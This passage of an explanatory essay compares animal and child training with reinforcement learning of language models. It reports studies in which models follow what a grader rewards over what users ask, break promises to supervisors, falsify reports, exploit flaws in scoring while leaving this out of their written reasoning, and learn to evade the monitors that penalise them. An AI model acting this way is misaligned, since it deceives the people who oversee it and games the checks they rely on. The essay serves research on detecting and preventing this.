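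It is also unclear whether to teach the examples together or one after another. Two studies that Schumacher and colleagues cite reached opposite conclusions about which is more efficient.

### Fading a cue found by accident

A teacher who has found a spurious cue can use it as a prompt. If a dog lies down in the park only when the mat is there, the trainer can take the mat along, say "down", and reward the dog. The trainer then folds the mat in half, folds it again, and then leaves it at home, running probes along the way. If a child relies on a hand movement, the teacher can make the movement smaller or delay it until after the instruction.

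Fading the mat teaches the dog to respond without it, but the dog may still lie down whenever it sees a mat. So the trainer should also run some trials with the mat but no word, and give no food if the dog lies down. Brown and Young's agents often kept valuing a feature after training had moved on to another goal, which is a reason to repeat this test later.

### How often gains carry over

Reviews are more encouraging than Rincover and Koegel's four children might suggest. Carruthers and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of early social communication therapy for autistic children. In nine trials, the children learned the skill in the original setting and researchers also tested it elsewhere. Eight of the nine found at least some carry-over to other people, places or activities, though not for every skill. The reviewers conclude that the evidence does not support the common belief that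 autistic children generally cannot transfer what they learn.

Nine is a small number of trials, and "at least some" is an easy standard to meet. The review also left out three trials that found no learning in the original setting, so its results do not show how often therapy overall leads to everyday gains. Earlier reviews of smaller experiments found that, on average, children used their new skills about as often in new settings as in the original ones, but results varied widely.

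Many researchers never check which cue is in control. Of the 74 studies of sharing, helping and similar skills that Arredulfo and colleagues found, 19 did not test whether the skill carried over or lasted. In 36 of the other 55, a member of the research team was present during the tests. Some of the children in those 36 studies may have shared because they saw someone who had rewarded them for it before.

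## What this means for people who oversee trained systems

A researcher who has rewarded children for sharing can leave the room and watch by camera to see whether they still share, but the developer of a language model has no such easy test. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually a program, such as one that runs tests on code the model has written) scores every attempt, so all the good behavior that training strengthens happens under supervision. A model that does well may have learned to do what its developers intend, to do whatever the grader scores highly, or to behave well only when a task looks graded.

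### A cue that every task shares

Teachers usually remove spurious cues by varying the lessons, but a feature present in every task remains even after ten million tasks. Supervision is such a feature, so adding new kinds of task to training does not remove it.

A model that is always supervised during training won't necessarily come to depend on supervision. The grader scores both right and wrong answers, so its presence doesn't help the model choose between them. LeBlanc's dog learned to sit for the mother but not for the child because it spent time with both and only the mother rewarded it. A model that never makes an unsupervised attempt during training can't learn that such attempts earn nothing, so its training doesn't settle what it would do unsupervised.

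When a program's tests are incomplete, code can pass them and earn full reward without really working. This gives a model more reason to learn what the grader rewards, since a model that works out what the tests check will sometimes earn a reward that a model trying to write good code would miss. Researchers call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and a model can do it out of narrow habit, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeker does not always hack, because it will behave well if it believes that good behavior earns the reward.

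### Where the comparison with animals fails

A dog can see its trainer and hear the click, but a language model's grader, like the teaching rod in LURE, is often absent from what the learner observes. The model can respond only to things that tend to accompany grading, such as a file of tests. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, agrees that the grader is not a person who "claps or frowns", but reports that models reason about graders and search for them.

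A model can also learn about graders by reading. A dog has to discover what earns food mostly by trying things, but a language model has read descriptions of how developers train language models and may apply them to a task it has never seen. Rescorla and Wagner's rule doesn't cover this, because it lets a cue gain strength only through repeated trials.

Another difference favors developers, who usually stop adjusting a model's network before they release it. A dog keeps learning at home and may stop lying down for the children if they never reward it, but a released model whose network is fixed can't gradually unlearn good behavior when people stop rewarding it. The animal experiments are therefore useful for designing tests, but they don't reliably predict how often models will fail them.

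### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model following a grader's criterion over the user's request. When the user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the input described a grader that rewards even numbers, the model answered 4.

The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it does not show how common such behavior is. A capable model may also recognize a note about a grader as a test and do what the tester seems to want. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore describes a method that changes the model's beliefs (the information it acts on) through further training, without adding anything to the input.

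The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party prefers and not how AI models behave, so that the copies have no behavior to imitate. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers calculate

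gap = R(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer *f*)

R is the share of programs with feature *f*, here comprehensions. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users, and zero if the documents make no difference.

An earlier version of the method described only one party's preferences, and it failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required Python comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law, so it used them. When the documents instead described two parties with conflicting preferences, the method was tested on a set of short Python tasks and correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models aimed to please.

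Højmark and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o3 at several points in a capabilities-only training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, the gap in favor of the grader tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model was becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to documents in general.

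They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty; the other set reversed these. The table shows the percentage of about 300 attempts per condition in which the model broke its promise.

| Point in training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
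|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Differences between percentages are compressed near 0 and 100, so the researchers also compare odds. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. A second honesty test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

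The late model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. It already behaved as if finishing was what counted, and it mostly kept its promise only after reading that the grader values honesty. The early model's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it much more honest, possibly by drawing attention to honesty.

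As another check, the researchers measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap from 33 to 86 points. It changed Kimi K2.5's gap much less, which fits Redwood's view that this model had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

Overseers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal reward-seeking. In tests designed to bring out this behavior, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but acted to suit it in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of attempts, the model acted to suit the grader without mentioning it.

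### Why more variety may not help

A reward can strengthen a trait that the grader never checks for. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that show a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward:

Cov(s, r) = p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

Here *s* is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if not, *r* is the reward, and *p* is the share of attempts that show the trait. The average reward is r₁ with the trait and r₀ without it. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts begin with reasoning about what the grader will check. If 60 percent of these succeed, compared with 40 percent of the others, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.032, which is positive, so the trait becomes more common.

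Biologists use a fuller version of this formula, the Price equation, to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In a small simulated learner trained with GRPO, traits became more common if they tended to accompany reward and rarer if they tended to accompany failure, although the reward function was the same throughout.

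Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, offers a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when training should favor reward-seeking. It suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

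Suppose a developer can run 12,000 training attempts. With ten kinds of task, the model gets 1,200 attempts at each and can learn methods that suit that task alone. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 12 attempts at each, which is very little practice at any method specific to one kind. But on all 12,000 attempts, it can practice working out what will score well.

Varied tasks favor general habits over narrow ones, including good habits such as reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. Variety doesn't by itself favor pleasing the grader over doing what the developer intends, because the two earn different rewards only on tasks where they conflict. A competent reward-seeker and a faithful model earn the same reward if the grader is right about every task, but if it is wrong about 2 percent of them, the reward-seeker has an advantage on those. Developers therefore have good reason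 to make graders more accurate as well as tasks more varied.

Even with a perfect grader, training would not remove reward-seeking. Moving the coin during training corrected the CoinRun agent because running to the right no longer worked. But Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model correctly predicts what its grader rewards, it will also do well on any new tasks the developer adds, so training has no failures to correct.

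Varied training helps with cues that can change. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of programming tasks and had begun to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on chats made it behave well in tests that looked like chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. Before relying on variety, a developer should check which cues the new tasks change.

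### What the studies leave open

One attempt to replicate the main finding has already failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't overturn the original result, because it was a course project on one model and Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3. But overseers shouldn't assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

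The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. Anthropic reported related evidence from a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which increasingly tracked during training how easily it could exploit a task's scoring. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it received less reward.

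The experiment also doesn't test the situation that worries overseers most, in which a model believes there is no grader. Both sets of documents describe a grader with preferences, so the results show only that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards.

The gap also doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. The model might seek reward for its own sake or for another purpose, such as keeping developers from changing it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. An overseer who tests only for reward-seeking could miss them.

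### Inoculation prompting

Scaffold dependence is usually a failure, but a developer can use it to keep an unwanted trait from spreading. In inoculation prompting, which researchers introduced in 2025, the developer trains the model on inputs that include an instruction to show the trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The developer hopes the trait will depend on the instruction and disappear without it.

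Tan and colleagues tested this with training answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. To teach the model only the capitals, they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training inputs. The model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

The reason is probably similar to blocking. When a model learns from an example answer, its network changes roughly in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability it already gave that answer. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish from 1 percent to 90 percent, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, but still has to learn the capitals. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better if they strongly produced the unwanted behavior before training, as this explanation would predict.

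MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried the method in reinforcement learning. When they told the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, it still exploited the scoring in more than 99 percent of attempts, but its misbehavior in other situations fell by 75 to 90 percent. One explanation is that a model with permission to exploit the scoring is not practicing disobedience. A developer who wanted honest code would still have had to deal with the cheating.

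Inoculation can also fail to contain the trait. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy and cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which it still led to unwanted behavior in new situations. The trait remains in the network, and ordinary text that resembles the instruction might bring it out, just as a dog that no longer needs its mat may still lie down when it sees one. So a developer should test the model with similar instructions as well as with none. The developer also has to know before training starts which trait to name.

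*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes a way to remove part of the network instead of an instruction. During training, a monitor flags attempts that seem to exploit the grader. Learning from these attempts changes only a set of extra parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. In models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, deleting them reduced or stopped the unwanted behavior, and the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks.

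Deleting the extra parameters worked even though the monitor made systematic mistakes. When the researchers instead used the monitor to penalize the models, the models learned to exploit the grader in ways the monitor missed. The comparison favors deletion, since a deleted part of a network can't respond to any cue. But if the monitor misses an attempt entirely, it can't direct what the model learns from that attempt into the extra parameters.

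Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* accepts that flawed training may strengthen some unwanted motivation and proposes trying to make that motivation a harmless one. Developers would need to predict which motivation a change in training will strengthen. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, urges humility about such predictions, because training can change what a model does without changing why it does it.

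### Approving the steps and approving the whole

A learner can perform every action perfectly and still combine them in a way its supervisor would never have approved. Suppose a household robot has permission to open the front door and to unclip the dog's lead. Each action is harmless alone, but if the robot does one right after the other, the dog may run into the street. A learner may also fail at the combined task itself. He and colleagues found that models could be nearly perfect at single operations and still fail at tasks that combined them.

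The honesty test has the same structure. An agent may promise not to use a tool, and in most tasks it may also use the tool. A checker that examines each step separately will find both acceptable, so it needs a record of both steps to detect the broken promise. Some limits also apply only to the total. A rule that no purchase may exceed $50 does not stop an agent from making 100 purchases.

Step-level checks are still useful. They can stop a harmful action before it happens, whereas a check of the final result comes too late if the action can't be undone. They also show where a failure began and can catch bad reasoning behind a correct answer. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained one program to judge each step of a mathematical solution and another to judge solutions by their final answers. When each program picked the most promising of many solutions to each problem, the one that judged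 steps picked a correct solution for 78 percent of problems, compared with 72 percent for the other. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a solution made entirely of valid steps is valid.

Checking several steps in a task adds protection only if the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose a checker misses a bad step 20 percent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will miss all three bad steps in a task only 0.8 percent of the time. If its mistakes all have the same cause, such as having no record of an earlier promise, it may miss all three 20 percent of the time.

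Using a step checker's verdicts as rewards makes the checker another grader. In the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one reader suggests rewarding a good outcome only when principled reasoning led to it. This could discourage some bad strategies, but it would also reward the model for producing reasoning that the checker approves. Cloud's experiments with penalties show that this risk is real. A developer should therefore keep at least one checker out of the reward so its results remain independent evidence.

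### A sign-off procedure

Before approving a trained system for use, an overseer can put together a record of the help it had and the cues it may still rely on:

1. List every scaffold, including solution prefixes, skill files, supporting forces, special instructions and extra inputs. If an automatic teacher wrote the advice, as in AutoScaffold, keep every version.
2. Record when each scaffold was last present, and whether it disappeared gradually or all at once.
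3. Report results without each scaffold, and without all of them together, on whole tasks that played no part in training. Give the number of attempts as well as the success rate.
4. Name the cues that nobody could remove, such as the grader, and describe any indirect tests of them.
5. State which uses the evidence supports, and under what conditions.

The record should also include how many versions of the system the developer tested. Suppose ten versions each fail 5 percent of the time, and each is tested with 20 independent probes. Any one version has a 36 percent chance of passing all 20, but the chance that at least one of the ten will pass them all is about 99 percent. A developer who picks the version that passed should test it again with new probes, because the first set was used to choose it.

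Here is an invented record for an agent that handles refunds in an online shop, after 180 training steps.

| Help or cue | Last present | Result without it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six skill files | Step 120 | 294 of 300 refunds correct, and 295 with the files | No sign of dependence |
| Instruction allowing shortcuts | Step 180 | No shortcuts in 300 attempts, but 6 in 300 with similar wording | The trait is still there |
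| Invented customers | Step 180 | 97 of 100 copies of real requests handled correctly | Encouraging, but a small sample |
| Automatic grader | Step 180 | No direct test. Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader differed by 12 points | Some reliance on what the grader rewards |

In the second row, the agent took no shortcuts in 300 attempts, so its shortcut rate is probably below 1 percent, but only for inputs like those in the test. It took six shortcuts when given similar wording, which is a reason to screen customers' messages for such wording or to train the agent again.

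This record could justify letting the agent issue small refunds of the kinds tested, with a daily limit on the total and human review of a random sample. The limit applies regardless of what the agent has learned about its grader. The record does not justify larger payments, new kinds of request or an end to the reviews, since nobody has tested how the agent behaves when it believes no one will check. If the developer trains the agent further, even on an unrelated task, the overseer should repeat the tests, because the new training may add new scaffolds and strengthen old cues.
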